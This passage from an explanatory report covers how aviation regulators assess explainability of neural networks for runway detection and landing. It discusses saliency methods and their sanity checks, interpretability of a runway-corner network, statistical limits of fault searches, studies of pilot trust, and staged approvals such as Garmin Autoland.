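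To explain how the network works, the developer lists who needs an explanation and why, then chooses methods that meet those needs. The explanations should at least help link inputs to outputs, find bias that remains after training, and show that the network has no unintended behaviour. EASA expects to apply these objectives at every AI level and to adjust them mainly by how serious a failure would be.

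The system must also estimate its confidence in each output, monitor whether it is still within its operating conditions, and supply data for a recording, which on an aircraft has to survive a crash. If investigators recovered the camera images, they could run the same fixed network on them to reproduce the error, then alter the images to look for what caused the error.

EASA sets specific objectives for explanations to the pilot from Level 1B, where the system helps the pilot choose what to do. These explanations must be clear, relevant, suitably detailed and well timed, and the pilot must be able to ask for more. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because the gear affects the aircraft's performance. EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens during an emergency. At Level 3B there is no pilot or operator to inform,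 so explanations are only for developers, regulators and investigators.

EASA also requires the developer to ensure that each explanation given to the pilot is valid. Its concept paper suggests ways to make explanations clear, relevant and timely, but no way to show that they are true. Explanations also cannot replace learning assurance, since EASA considers explainability impractical without it.

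The later European documents extend this approach. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that NPA 2025-07 aims for systems that are "technically reliable and operationally understandable". Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* connects the agency's guidance to the AI Act's articles on transparency and human oversight. Because the proposed third issue of the concept paper adds Level 3, it relies more on explanations prepared before or after the flight.

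The FAA sets no comparable list of objectives. In its roadmap, the FAA says conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of a design, an assumption that doesn't readily extend to AI. A learned component's internal dynamics have no explanation beyond its inputs and outputs. The FAA lists explainability as a research topic, but it also proposes an industry standard for validating some learned components as black boxes. It wants pilots to have a solid understanding of how the automation operates and malfunctions.

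### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For images, the result is usually a coloured overlay called a saliency map. EASA lists saliency maps among its illustrative methods and refers developers to Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* for details.

The simplest method is to cover part of the image and run the network again. Suppose the cargo fleet's network places the aircraft 2 metres left of the centreline, and engineers cover four areas in turn with a grey square:

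| Area covered | Change in the estimated sideways position |
|---|---|
| Threshold stripes | 9 m |
| Runway edge | 6 m |
| Hangar beside the runway | 0.2 m |
| Sky | 0 m |

These results would suggest that the network uses the runway. If covering the hangar moved the estimate by 9 metres, engineers would have found a serious weakness, because other airports have no hangar there.

Covering every small area takes many runs, so other methods use the gradient. For an output *y* and the brightness *xᵢ* of pixel *i*, the attribution is

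∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*

This is how fast the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation is much like the one used in training, except that it varies the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

A gradient describes only small changes, which can be misleading. Let *a* and *b* measure how visible the runway's left and right edges are, from 0 to 1, and suppose the network's confidence is

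*y* = min(1, *a* + *b*)

When both edges are fully visible, *a* + *b* is 2 and *y* stays at 1 after any small change, so both gradients are zero, as if neither edge mattered. Covering either edge alone also leaves *y* at 1, but covering both reduces it to zero.

A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank image and adding up the gradients as the real image gradually appears. Here it gives each edge half the credit. But the result depends on the starting image. If that image is black, a completely black pixel gets no credit, so dark tarmac could be missing from the map even if the network depends on it.

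All these maps show where the important pixels are but not what the network does with them. Two networks could both use the runway edges, and one could still misjudge the edges' position in glare.

### Attribution maps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend at all on the network they are meant to explain. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, starting near the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

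Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed the tests. Maps from another method, guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the network's upper layers were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness without using the network. This would be a particular problem for runway images, where the runway often has the longest, straightest edges. Such a map would highlight them whether the network was good or useless, and an assessor could take it as proof that the network relies on the runway.

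Later researchers questioned the randomization test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the results came from the choice of images and tasks, and they supported this with simple tasks of their own. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that uninformative maps can score well. They also showed that strong signals from the lower layers tend to remain influential after the upper layers are randomized, so even a faithful map needn't change completely. A method may therefore pass the test and still be wrong, though failing it is a reason for suspicion.

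Another approach is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether performance drops. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrained the network after each removal, because a network that hasn't been retrained might fail only because images with holes are unfamiliar. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, although some that combined many noisy maps did better. Retraining makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it produces a different network from the one an assessor would have to approve.

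Maps can still lead engineers to real faults. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues used them and came to suspect that an image classifier recognized horses partly from a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. They confirmed this by adding the tag to a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

Misleading clues are harder to find when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to use such clues. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at revealing clues the user didn't already suspect, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also pointed to a misleading clue in networks that did not use it. A wet runway in low sun changes the whole image, so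 as a clue it may be more like the blur than the printed tag.

### Looking inside a runway network

Mechanistic interpretability examines a network's internal calculations instead of ranking pixels by importance. In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues at Stanford applied it to a network that finds the four corners of a runway. The aircraft's position is then calculated from those corners. With a typical approach and camera, corner errors above 2 pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

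Their network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information between them. It splits each 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. For each corner, a small final stage scores every patch and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The corner's estimated position is the weighted average of the patch centres. This stage has only about 1,500 adjustable values, so most of the processing needed to locate the corners must happen before it. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 384 numbers that represent each patch.

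They trained the network on LARD 2.0, the set of artificial runway images, using four of its visual styles. They cropped each image around the runway, as if an earlier system had already found it, and added a coloured square to show which of several parallel runways to use. One version started from a network already trained on a large collection of general images, and the other from random weights:

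| Version | Median error on test images | Mean error on test images | Weight on runway content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on general images | 1.9 pixels | 4.4 pixels | 82% |
| Trained from random weights | 3.2 pixels | 7.4 pixels | 80% |

To obtain the last column, the researchers first built a dictionary of 512 features. Each feature is a pattern across the 384 numbers, and the dictionary describes every patch as a mixture of at most eight:

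patch ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*₅₁₂*d*₅₁₂

Here *d* is a feature and *x* is its strength, which is zero for most features in any one patch. The algorithm alternates between choosing the best few features for each patch and adjusting the features to improve the fit. The resulting dictionary accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in a held-out batch.

The researchers then divided the features into runway content and image style by comparing how often each appeared in the four visual styles. A feature present in 4, 4, 5 and 5 per cent of patches varies little between styles, so it probably represents something common to all runway images. One present in 16, 1, 1 and 0 per cent has the same average but probably reflects the look of one image source. They measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation by the average, which gives about 0.1 for the first feature and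 1.5 for the second. They classified the half of the features with the lowest values as content and the rest as style.

Valentin and colleagues checked a few features by viewing the image patches where each was strongest. The content features responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while the style features responded to textures and rendering faults. They describe the selection as slightly curated, so it illustrates the split between content and style but doesn't show how often that split is correct.

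Finally, they estimated how much the corner predictions rely on each feature by multiplying the feature's average strength by the size of its effect on the patch scores. Content features accounted for 82 per cent of the total in the better network, with a spread of about 5 percentage points over five training runs.

This is encouraging, but the measure could give a large reliance score to a feature that has no effect on the answer. The final stage compares patches with each other, so a feature equally strong in all 256 patches would add the same amount to every patch's score and leave the estimated corner where it was. If that feature appeared in every image, it would also count as content, because it wouldn't vary between styles.

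The split is also limited because it always labels half the features as content, even in a poor network. Valentin and colleagues also point out that anything all four image sources share, such as clear skies, could be mislabeled as content, so a network that depended on clear skies might appear to rely on the runway.

### A monitor built from the features

The same researchers built a monitor that checks whether the network has found enough familiar features to justify a prediction. It treats each feature as present or absent and calculates

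P(usable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + Σ *βⱼaⱼ*))

where *aⱼ* is 1 if feature *j* is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers required *b* to be zero or negative and every *β* to be zero or positive. With no features present, the monitor therefore never rates an image as more likely usable than not, and each feature found can only raise the rating. Their fitting method also favours using few features. One setting kept 34 of the 512 on average, of which 78 per cent were content. The remaining style features could raise confidence in an image simply because its appearance was familiar.

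This monitor achieved an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen usable image scores higher than a randomly chosen unusable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three usable images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three unusable ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the usable image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

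The number of errors a monitor will miss in service depends on where the developer sets the alarm threshold, so it can't be determined from AUROC alone. If the scores for usable and unusable images follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 that rejected only 1 usable image in 1,000 would catch about 27 per cent of the unusable ones. To miss only 1 unusable image in 1,000, it would have to reject about 73 per cent of the usable ones. Neither setting would suit a landing system that relied on single images.

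The researchers also made the unusable test images by cropping the originals so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame, which limits the test more than its use of simulated pictures does. The test shows that the monitor can usually tell whether the runway is in view, but not whether it can detect when the network has put a clearly visible runway in the wrong place, which is the cargo fleet's problem in low sun. The researchers had also built the feature dictionary from the test images, so the monitor's final test wasn't entirely independent.

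Valentin and colleagues consider a full explanation of the network out of reach for now, and instead propose necessary conditions, which a sound network must meet but a faulty one might also meet. They present the work as evidence towards meeting EASA's objective that a system build its own "situation representation". In its guidance on systems that collaborate with people, EASA uses that term for a whole system's picture of the aircraft, its surroundings and its user. Applying it to the internal numbers of one network is the researchers' own interpretation.

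### What the assessor should check

An explanation should predict what the network does on new images. Suppose a developer says that the cargo fleet's network depends on the threshold stripes. Before running the network, the assessor can ask the developer which of 1,000 new images will cause large errors. If the developer picks 60 with worn stripes, and those include 40 of the 50 that cause large errors, the explanation has been useful. Choosing 60 images at random would find about three of the 50. The assessor should keep the test images away from whoever prepares the explanation, since almost any explanation can be adjusted to fit errors already seen.

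If an explanation is correct, changing the feature it names should also change the output. Engineers could repaint the stripes in a simulated image and compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere. In the Stanford network, they could subtract one feature from every patch and measure how far the corners move. Valentin and colleagues leave this kind of experiment to future work, so their 82 per cent figure describes how the network's weights and features align but does not directly test what causes its answers.

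Such a test would need to look at individual images as well as averages. An 18 per cent reliance on style could mean 18 per cent in every image. It could also mean 10 per cent in nine images out of ten and 90 per cent in the tenth:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

If the tenth image were the one with low sun on a wet runway, the average would hide the danger.

The assessor should also find out whether a bad network would fail the test. In the Stanford comparison, the network trained from random weights had much larger errors but almost the same content score, so a bad network might pass. Valentin and colleagues say the score can't explain the difference in performance. Both networks had learned the task reasonably well, so a stronger check would include networks with deliberate faults, such as one trained to find the runway from a nearby hangar.

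The results of that check determine how strongly a pass indicates that a network is sound. Suppose half of all candidate networks are sound and 95 per cent of sound networks pass. If 90 per cent of faulty networks also pass, a pass raises the probability that a network is sound from 50 to 51 per cent. If 10 per cent of faulty networks pass, a pass raises that probability to 90 per cent.

### Finding a fault and finding none

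One confirmed fault can be enough to reject a network. Suppose an explanation leads engineers to suspect low sun on wet runways, and they test 1,000 independent approaches in those conditions. The network misplaces the runway on ten. With 95 per cent confidence, its error rate there is at least 5.4 in 1,000. These conditions occur on 1 approach in 1,000, so the overall rate is at least

5.4/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 5.4 in a million landings

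This rate is more than 5,000 times the limit of one in a billion. Even if such weather were 100 times rarer than the engineers think, the rate would still be over 50 times the limit, and other faults could only add to it. The regulator can therefore refuse to let the network land the aircraft without an independent safeguard, whether or not the explanation was complete.

A search that finds nothing gives no such figure. Suppose that, before the search, there is a 10 per cent chance that the network has a fault causing one dangerous error in 100,000 landings, and that it has no other faults. If the search would find this fault nine times out of ten, the chance that it is still there after a clean result is

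(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

The expected error rate is then 1.1 per cent of 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 9 million landings. That is roughly 110 times the limit, even with a good search and generous assumptions.

To bring the expected rate down to one in a billion, the search could miss no more than about 9 such faults in 10,000. By the 3/*n* formula, the developer would have to plant about 3,300 faults in test networks and find every one to support that claim with 95 per cent confidence. The planted faults would also have to be as hard to find as the ones that training produces by accident. Even then, the result would depend on the initial 10 per cent and on the assumption that no other kind of fault exists, and the search can't establish either.

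## Deciding how much weight explanations deserve

Nobody can explain in detail how a human pilot's brain recognizes a runway, yet regulators license people to land airliners. They judge pilots by their training, flight hours and test results. A developer could therefore argue that a neural network with good test results shouldn't need an explanation either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue more generally that critics often hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people, who can't see much of their own reasoning.

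### What a pilot's licence establishes

An airline pilot in the United States must normally have 1,500 flight hours and a medical certificate, and pass a written exam and a practical test known as a check ride. The examiner first questions the applicant about the aircraft and its procedures. The applicant then flies normal and emergency manoeuvres within set tolerances, such as keeping the airspeed within 5 knots of the target on an instrument approach. Airlines keep testing their pilots in simulators throughout their careers. Europe's multi-crew licence allows a copilot to start with as few as 240 hours, many of them in simulators.

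Neither total would prove much by itself. By the 3/*n* formula, 1,500 hours without a fatal accident would show only that a pilot's fatal accident rate is below 1 in 500 hours, whereas airlines have about one fatal accident in 14 million hours. The licence is stronger evidence because it places the new pilot in a large group whose accident rate is known. Pilots who passed similar tests fly airliners for about 100 million hours a year, and regulators can see how often those flights end in accidents.

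A new AI pilot does not belong to such a group. An airline learns something about the next pilot it hires when 300 others pass a check ride, but 300 copies of a network give the same answers to the same images, so testing them all reveals no more than testing one. The comparison with human pilots therefore supports only the conclusion that regulators can approve a decision-maker nobody fully understands if they have a long record of similar ones.

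### How people and networks fail

Human pilots differ, so their mistakes do too. Suppose 1 pilot in 100 has misunderstood a particular warning. If an airline's 1,000 pilots each meet that warning once, about ten will respond wrongly. Suppose instead that an AI pilot flies all the aircraft, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that its training left it with the same fault. Most likely every response will be right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will be wrong. The average is ten wrong responses in both cases, but with human pilots the airline can learn from the first incident while nearly all its other pilots are still responding correctly.

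One advantage of shared behaviour is that engineers can correct a fault once and install the correction in every aircraft, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one, and some will forget.

Regulators also have long experience of how people fail, and have built rules around it. They know that pilots get tired, for example, which is one reason for limits on duty hours and for having two pilots. According to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), 76.8 per cent of 7,200 pilots had experienced at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Nearly a quarter said they fly when too tired or unfit and don't report it. A pilots' association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

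Two pilots don't fail independently, because they work the same hours. Suppose a rested pilot overlooks a wrongly set altitude 1 time in 100, an exhausted one overlooks it 1 time in 5, and 1 duty period in 20 leaves both exhausted. A single pilot would miss the error about 1 time in 51. Both would miss it about 1 time in 480, not the 1 in 2,600 you would get by multiplying their individual rates. Adding the second pilot still cuts missed errors by a factor of nine, whereas adding a second copy of a neural network that looks at the same image wouldn't cut them at all.

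An examiner can also question a pilot about situations that the check ride didn't include. The answers aren't always reliable, because people often don't know why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. An examiner therefore has to compare what pilots say with what they do, just as an assessor has to test an explanation of a network.

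### Why the FAA avoids treating AI as a person

One of the principles in the FAA's roadmap is "Avoid Personification". Describing a system as a colleague blurs who is responsible for its mistakes. It can also lead pilots to misjudge how the system fails, because a system that does a person's job in normal conditions may still break down in ways that no person would. A struggling copilot may hesitate, sound worried or ask for help, while a neural network that has mistaken a taxiway for the runway may show no drop in confidence in its position estimate. The FAA wants pilots to understand that they can't reason or negotiate with such a system.

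The agency applies this to its own vocabulary. It says AI can't take part in crew resource management, the methods crews use to share work and challenge each other's decisions, though AI can affect the crew's duties. The roadmap also avoids referring to "trust" in AI. According to The Air Current, the emphasis on AI as a tool is part of an emerging industry consensus.

A network with fixed weights behaves deterministically, and its results in service vary only because the images do. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) records one professional's suggestion that regulators treat AI like people because neither behaves deterministically, but that reason is wrong for such a network.

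Rejecting the comparison with people means that a check ride can't provide the same assurance about a network as about a pilot, because the examiner can't assume that a network which handles ten situations well will handle an eleventh as a trained person would. It leaves open whether a developer must supply an explanation.

### The claim that people cause most accidents

Developers often argue that an AI pilot only has to be better than the people it replaces, not perfect. Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that human error still causes 80 per cent of aviation accidents. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, replied that technology can improve safety but will never be a substitute for the pilots on board.

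George's figure is familiar. *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) cites estimates of 70 to 80 per cent, but these are for accidents that human error at least partly caused. Many of those accidents had other causes, and the people at fault may include mechanics and air traffic controllers, so removing the pilots would not prevent 80 per cent of accidents.

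The figure also leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. Suppose that, in 10 million flights, pilots' mistakes cause eight accidents. On 1,000 of the other flights, something else goes wrong that would destroy the aircraft if the pilots didn't deal with it, and they succeed in all but two cases. Human error then causes eight of the ten accidents. A new system that made no mistakes of its own but handled only 99 per cent of the 1,000 emergencies would still have ten accidents. If it handled 95 per cent, it would have 50.

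There are some data on how often pilots step in. A working group of the FAA and the aviation industry reported in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) that crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights. The figure came from trained observers who sat in the cockpit. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues used it in NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019) to put the accident statistics in context. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jet airliners made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents:

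- 80 per cent of 388 is about 310 accidents involving human error.
- 20 per cent of 244 million is about 49 million flights on which pilots managed a malfunction.

Crews managed roughly 157,000 malfunctions for each accident involving human error. Most of the 49 million malfunctions were minor, and many would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them, so the total is not a count of accidents prevented. To assess an AI pilot, we would need to know how many would have ended in an accident if the crew had not acted, and we can't determine that from the observations.

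Pilots make many mistakes that never appear in accident statistics. Merritt and Klinect, in *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (2006), report that observers saw at least one crew error on about 80 per cent of flights. Only about a quarter of the errors led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying too high or too fast. The rest were harmless, some by luck and some because a pilot noticed them in time. To show that a system is safer than a crew, a developer has to count these recoveries as well as the new errors the system would introduce.

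### Three views on explanations

The most developed arguments about explanations come from medicine and criminal justice, where a wrong decision can also seriously harm someone. Applying them to aviation takes some care, because they mostly depend on accuracy being measurable.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that proven accuracy is enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Convincing theories have also led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London wants regulators to require careful testing for each specific use, and not to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

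Drug trials can meet this standard because they only need to rule out fairly high rates of harm. A trial of 3,000 patients with no deaths from side effects shows that such deaths occur in fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000, which may be acceptable for a serious illness. The limit for a catastrophic landing error is a million times lower. London's argument works well for Pai's runway-sign system, because a developer could demonstrate the system's accuracy in 15,000 flights. It gives no reason to approve a network that lands the aircraft without a safeguard, because the argument depends mainly on proven accuracy, which the network lacks.

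Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining an opaque model after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90 per cent of cases misdescribes the model in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

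Rudin recommends models whose calculations a person can follow. In one of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used for this purpose. She disputes the common belief that a model has to be opaque to be accurate, especially when its inputs have a clear meaning, as age does and a pixel's brightness does not. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but these networks still learn from data what counts as similar.

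Her approach helps more than London's when testing can't show that failures are as rare as required, because engineers can analyse a readable rule in conditions that no test included, as with the flare formula. The cargo fleet's developer could keep the unreadable part small by using a network that only marks the runway's corners, like the one Valentin and colleagues studied, but the network could still mark them in the wrong place. Readable software can also be unsafe, as the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed.

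Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that explanations can support individual decisions at all. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they give the example of a heat map on a chest X-ray. The map may highlight the part of the lung where a doctor would look for pneumonia without showing which features there affected the network's output. The doctor is likely to assume that they were the ones a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, although they accept that explanations can help developers look for faults across many cases.

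For a landing network, their advice has the same gap as London's, since validation can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Their warning about single decisions is harder to dismiss, because a pilot who sees a highlighted runway on a display a few seconds before touchdown can easily take it as confirmation that the calculated position is right.

If a developer can't prove the failure rate, London's view implies giving the system a less critical function or adding an independent safeguard. Rudin's view implies designing the system with as little unreadable calculation as possible. Ghassemi and colleagues would give no credit for an explanation of a particular landing, but they would let engineers use explanations to search for faults before approval. The cargo fleet's developer could follow all this advice. The regulator could then give weight to an explanation that exposes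 a fault, or to a readable calculation that engineers have checked, but neither would prove the failure rate.

### Do explanations help people rely on AI correctly?

A good explanation should lead people to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the European and international pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, discusses this as calibrated trust. An experiment that measures only how much people trust a system can't show whether their trust is justified.

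Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested how explanations affect trust in automated advice with 12 airline-qualified pilots in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner* (2016). The pilots played ground dispatchers who had to find alternative airports for several aircraft under time pressure. A program recommended an airport, sometimes with a risk rating and sometimes with both the rating and the reasons for it. The pilots trusted the program more and checked its recommendations less when it gave more explanation. Checking less saves time when the advice is sound. But the program always recommended its best available option, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have helped the pilots notice a bad recommendation.

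A display of a decision aid's confidence is simpler than an explanation of its reasoning, and it has helped pilots fly better. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions with a fallible decision aid. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its confidence change during the flight, and they stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. The display showed pilots when to be careful, but it would be much less useful with a neural network whose confidence stays high when it is wrong.

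*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) describes a larger experiment that did test wrong advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 doctors and other clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure. Some saw advice from an AI model, with or without a heat map to explain it. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example to diagnose pneumonia too often in elderly patients.

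| AI advice | Change from the 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Sound model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have been a warning. But the improvement with the maps was only about 2 points, which could have been chance. Clinicians had more time to study the maps than a pilot would have during a landing.

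Readable models don't automatically solve the problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple formula were better at predicting the model's estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because the extra figures distracted them. This is a reason to keep the formula off a cockpit display, but it doesn't refute Rudin, because an engineer with weeks to examine a formula is in a different position.

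Explanations seem to help most when they make the answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier. In the cargo fleet, a pilot can act on "Camera and satellite positions differ by 38 metres", but would have to work out from a heat map of the runway whether anything is wrong.

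Another promising approach is to give pilots information before they have to decide. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested two kinds of support on 32 professional pilots who had to divert to another airport. One recommended an airport once they had to divert, and the other kept them informed about their options throughout the flight. Continuous information helped the pilots consider factors that the system didn't cover. They also decided faster when they received recommendations in addition to this information.

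Overall accuracy can hide a dangerous change in reliance. Suppose the cargo fleet's network is wrong on 1 landing in 1,000, or 100 times a year, and that an explanation changes the pilots' behaviour as follows:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong positions that pilots reject | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Correct positions that pilots reject | 5% of 99,900 | 1% of 99,900 |
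| Total wrong decisions a year | 5,035 | 1,059 |
| Wrong positions that pilots accept | 40 | 60 |

The explanation cuts pilots' wrong decisions by almost 80 per cent, and they would probably like it. But it also leads them to accept 50 per cent more dangerous errors. A developer who claims that explanations make pilots a better safeguard should therefore report accepted errors separately from unnecessary go-arounds.

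No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations help certification staff make better decisions. This is a serious gap because developers offer explanations to regulators as evidence. Researchers could give assessors a set of networks, some with planted faults, and provide explanations to only half the assessors. If the assessors with explanations approved more of the faulty networks than the others did, the explanations would be doing harm, even if everyone found them clear.

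### What aviation professionals accept

EASA has asked people in aviation how they feel about AI. Its survey closed in January 2024 with 231 valid respondents, all of whom worked with AI or expected it to affect them. They read eight imaginary scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. Berlenga gives these averages for all eight scenarios and for three of them:

| Scenario | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance |
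|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4.58 | 4.28 | 4.34 |
| AI starts a go-around automatically | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.27 |
| AI inspects the aircraft's structure | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.28 |
| AI monitors the pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.22 | 3.86 | 4.47 |

Most of these averages are barely positive, because the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, not the 3.5 given in Berlenga's report. EASA (2025) announced an average acceptance of 4.4, but that figure combines all three ratings. EASA also announced that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but the detailed results show 171 of 231, or nearly three-quarters.

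The go-around scenario is closest to the cargo fleet's landing system. The AI monitors the approach, sounds a warning and starts a go-around if it predicts that the landing will fail, and the pilot can override it. Half of those who answered would accept this, 34 per cent would not, and the rest had no opinion. Berlenga sorted the objectors' reasons into 330 items. Only 21 came under explainability, compared with 49 under human oversight and 35 under accountability, although a few remarks about transparency went into other categories. One respondent expected the system to cause more go-arounds, because a pilot may sensibly continue after slightly exceeding a single limit.

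In a scenario about air traffic control, 39 per cent of respondents held the organization that deploys an AI system accountable for its mistakes, and only 6 per cent held the person using it accountable. The FAA places responsibility first on the designer and maintainer, unless the law provides otherwise.

These ratings don't measure safety. The respondents judged short descriptions with no failure rates, and only some were pilots. If a developer halved the go-around system's error rate without changing its description, the ratings would stay the same, and a friendlier description could raise them without making the system safer. Acceptance can still affect safety, since pilots who distrust a useful warning may ignore it or switch it off. Observing pilots in a simulator, both when the warning is right and when it is wrong, would show whether they do.

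money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) ("Can we trust AI-assisted passenger flights?") reported in July that EASA was also preparing to survey the general public this year. The survey's five scenarios are automatic drone landings, air traffic planning, predictive maintenance, aircraft that taxi by themselves, and airport planning. None involves a neural network landing an airliner. The results will not decide whether EASA authorizes a system, which must pass the same technical tests regardless of public opinion.

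## Approving systems in stages and monitoring them in service

A developer who can't prove that a system is safe enough for every flight can ask to use it first where a failure would matter less. Roughly,

accident rate = how often a flight depends on the system × how often the system then fails × how often nothing else catches the failure

The number of deaths also depends on how many people are on board and below. Common restrictions each reduce one of these factors:

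| Restriction | What it reduces | How the benefit can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory use | Failures that nobody catches, because the pilot still decides | Pilots stop checking the advice |
| Emergency use | Flights that depend on the system | The system takes control when there is no emergency |
| Cargo only | People on board | The aircraft hits people on the ground |
| Remote areas | People on the ground | Few airports are close enough for a diversion |
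| Safety pilot aboard | Failures that nobody catches | The pilot reacts too late |

In its 2026 conference paper, EASA proposes matching the assurance effort to the risk and to "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". Some restrictions reduce the evidence needed more than others. Flying only cargo reduces the number of deaths in a crash, but the FAA would normally still class the loss of the aircraft as catastrophic. A safety pilot can lower the failure rate. If the invented cargo fleet's pilots caught 99 of every 100 dangerous position errors, a network that made such an error once in 100,000 landings would cause an accident once in 10 million. That is still 100 times the limit of one in a billion, and the developer would have to justify the assumption that pilots catch 99% of the errors.

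### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's emergency autoland system is a clear example of a restriction that worked. Garmin introduced it in 2019, and the FAA approved it in 2020 for the Piper M600, the Cirrus Vision Jet and the Daher TBM 940, according to King Air Magazine.

Anyone on board can activate Autoland by pressing a button. It also activates automatically if the pilot doesn't touch the controls for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure. It then compares airports by runway length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel, and flies to the one it selects. On the way, it gives the passengers updates and uses a synthetic voice to broadcast its plans on the emergency frequency and the airport's frequency. Near the airport, it lowers the flaps and landing gear. After touchdown, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

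Regulators have steadily approved Autoland for more aircraft. In September 2026 the FAA and EASA approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Two days later Epic Aircraft announced FAA approval for its E1000 AX, a single-engine turboprop. The Epic has several activation buttons around the cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*), which makes it easier for a frightened passenger to reach one but also increases the chance that someone will press one by mistake.

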